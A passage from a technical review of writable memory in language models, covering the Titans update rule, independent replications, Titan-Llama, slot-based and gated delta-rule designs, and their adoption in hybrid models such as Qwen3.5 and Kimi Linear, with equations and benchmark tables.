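3. To write, the model first measures how badly the memory predicts the new value from its key, using the loss $\ell_t = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's weights is the surprise signal, which is large when the text differs from what the memory has stored.
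4. It combines this gradient with the surprise from earlier tokens: $S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t$.
5. It fades the old weights and adds the result: $M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$.

The model computes new values of $\eta$, $\theta$ and $\alpha$ from each token. If the memory has a single layer and both $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are zero, the gradient is $2(M_{t-1}k_t - v_t)k_t^\top$ and the update is the delta rule with $\beta = 2\theta$. Titans therefore extends a simple form of fast weights with more layers, a running surprise and forgetting.

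With step 3 alone, the model would store little of what follows a surprising event, even if it matters, because the gradient shrinks once the memory has fitted the event. The running surprise addresses this. An $\eta$ near 1 keeps the memory updating for a while, and an $\eta$ near 0 drops the old surprise when the subject changes. The forgetting term makes room in a memory of limited size and clears it completely when $\alpha$ is 1.

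Ordinary training sets the three matrices and the rules for $\eta$, $\theta$ and $\alpha$, so the memory learns how to memorise. To speed this up, Titans splits the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory at the start of that chunk. It then combines them with a parallel scan, the method later used to parallelise the NTM.

The largest model had 760 million weights. On a Wikipedia text, its memory reached a perplexity of 20.0 without attention, compared with 25.2 for a transformer and 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, a matrix memory that uses the delta rule. The best model combining the memory with attention reached 18.6. Another test hides a short item in 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. In its hardest version, the memory alone found the item 80.6% of the time and a version with attention found it 95.2% of the time, while three other models with fixed-size memories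 never found it.

Behrouz and colleagues also removed one part of the memory at a time:

| Version of the memory | Perplexity | Accuracy on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.0 | 92.7% |
| One layer only | 28.5 | 85.3% |
| No running surprise | 29.0 | 87.1% |
| No forgetting | 29.0 | 85.6% |

Each part of Titans helped, but none was decisive on its own. Titans also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, which hides bAbI stories inside very long documents. That comparison favours Titans because it had been trained on the benchmark and GPT-4 had not, and networks readily learn the patterns in bAbI.

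Independent results are more mixed. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to fill in several details because no official code was available. Their version of Titans was about as accurate as a plain transformer at predicting missing words (5.5% against 5.6%), and it ranked the right film slightly lower when recommending films. The memory did help, since removing it lowered the quality of the film rankings from 0.44 to 0.34 on a scale up to 1. But the results barely changed when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning. Their models were small and read only 32 to 128 tokens at a time, so this is limited evidence about large ones.

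### Adding Titans to an existing model

Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, found a way to add the memory to a finished language model without changing its weights. They start from the fact that one can split an attention read exactly into a part for older text and a part for recent text:

$$O = \lambda\, O_{\text{old}} + (1 - \lambda)\, O_{\text{recent}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the total attention weight that falls on older tokens. They replaced $O_{\text{old}}$ with a read from a Titans memory and trained a small gate to estimate $\lambda$. In the first four layers of a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, attention covered only the current segment, and all information from earlier segments had to come from the memory. The other layers kept full attention.

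The new parts amount to 1% of the weights. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, accuracy rose from 23.9%, about the level of guessing, to 40.5%. That baseline is the same model with segmented attention and no memory. Compared with the original model, recall held up well on short texts but not on long ones:

| Task | Original, 4,000 tokens | With memory, 4,000 tokens | Original, 32,000 tokens | With memory, 32,000 tokens |
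|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 78.7% |
| Find one fact among many similar ones | 82.0% | 91.3% | 57.3% | 39.3% |
| Find several facts | 99.5% | 96.5% | 83.5% | 34.5% |

Training used texts of at most 16,000 tokens, so part of the drop is a failure to generalise to longer ones. The rest probably comes from limited capacity, since a fixed-size memory has to compress more text as the length grows. Generation is 37% faster at medium lengths.

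### Slots and addresses return

Titans has no memory slots. It can correct the value stored under a given key, but its forgetting term decays the whole memory at once, whereas an NTM could erase one entry of one slot. Several designs from 2026 restore more of the NTM's control over its memory.

In *Consolidator*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) returned to slots with learned addresses, using a Phasor Memory Network, which arranges its slots in a tree and stores numbers as angles. The model writes into short-term slots as it reads. At the end of each segment, a small trained network transforms the contents of each short-term slot and adds the result to a long-term slot. The model then clears the short-term slots and its record of the tokens. The long-term contents also influence which slots the model chooses next.

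To test whether such a memory can be updated, they showed the model eight examples of a rule on the digits 0 to 9, such as "add 3 and keep the last digit". A second segment gave eight examples of a different rule under the same address. After the model had cleared everything except the long-term slots, it had to apply the second rule to a new digit. They trained only the small network, which has 12,350 of the model's 30 million weights.

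| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Trained transformation, long-term memory guides the choice of slots | 87.0% |
| Trained transformation, long-term memory does not guide the choice | 44.4% |
| Short-term contents added without transformation | 18.3% |
| Empty long-term memory | 11.0% |

Adding raw contents preserved the first rule well across a reset (86.9% correct), but the second rule then mixed with the first. The trained transformation overcame this mixing, and most of its success depended on the memory's contents influencing where the model wrote next. The NTM's search by content also let memory contents influence where it wrote.

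The need for a separate transformation is less clear. When Goo and colleagues trained the whole model, raw addition reached 91.3% and the trained transformation 93.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The task was also very small. It used one address, and its two segments were short enough to fit in the attention window together. The experimenters decided when each segment ended.

*Delta N-gram* (2026) restores overwriting instead. Its memory is a table of rows that belong to short sequences of tokens. For a single write, a learned gate $\beta$ mixes the new vector $v$ into row $j$:

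$$\Delta_j \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\,\Delta_j + \beta v$$

A gate of 1 replaces the row completely. Rows can also fade with time, and clearing the table removes everything stored about a user. The tokens determine the rows, so the model does not learn where to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) keeps the matrix memory but adds separate gates for erasing and writing, which come closest to the NTM's erase and add vectors.

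| Design | Overwriting | Erasing | Learned addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | Yes | Any entry of any slot | Yes, by content and position |
| Titans | By correcting the value under a key | The whole memory fades | No slots |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | By correcting the value under a key | Separate erase gate | No slots |
| Delta N-gram | Yes | Rows fade, or the user clears the table | No, the tokens fix the row |
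| Consolidator | No, it adds | Short-term slots only | Yes, through a tree |

### What large models have adopted

Some widely used models now have a writable memory, a matrix updated by the delta rule. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear also replaces most of its attention layers with this kind of memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined these two families and two others that combine attention with a different recurrent design, in models with up to 397 billion weights.

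The update in Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ to the delta rule:

$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that in Kimi's version each entry of the key has its own forgetting factor, so the memory can drop some kinds of information and keep others.

The main advantage of mixing the two kinds of layer is that it saves memory. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers have to store keys and values for every token, which cuts that storage to about 25% of what it would be if every layer did so. It also reports that having one layer without this storage for every layer with it wasted memory, while having seven hurt recall. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the mixture beat full attention on eight of nine benchmarks, though the comparison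 does not show which component was responsible.

None of these models relies on the matrix alone. The Qwen3.8-Next designers kept some full attention because a fixed-size memory can hardly reproduce exact tokens from far back, a limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved for copying. In tests by Pan and Behrouz, a Gated DeltaNet baseline found a hidden pass-key every time in 8,000 tokens, half the time in 16,000 and 26% of the time in 32,000. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a second arrangement in frontier models, which combines the matrix with attention over a window of recent tokens. This keeps the total memory constant but loses exact access to tokens older than the window.
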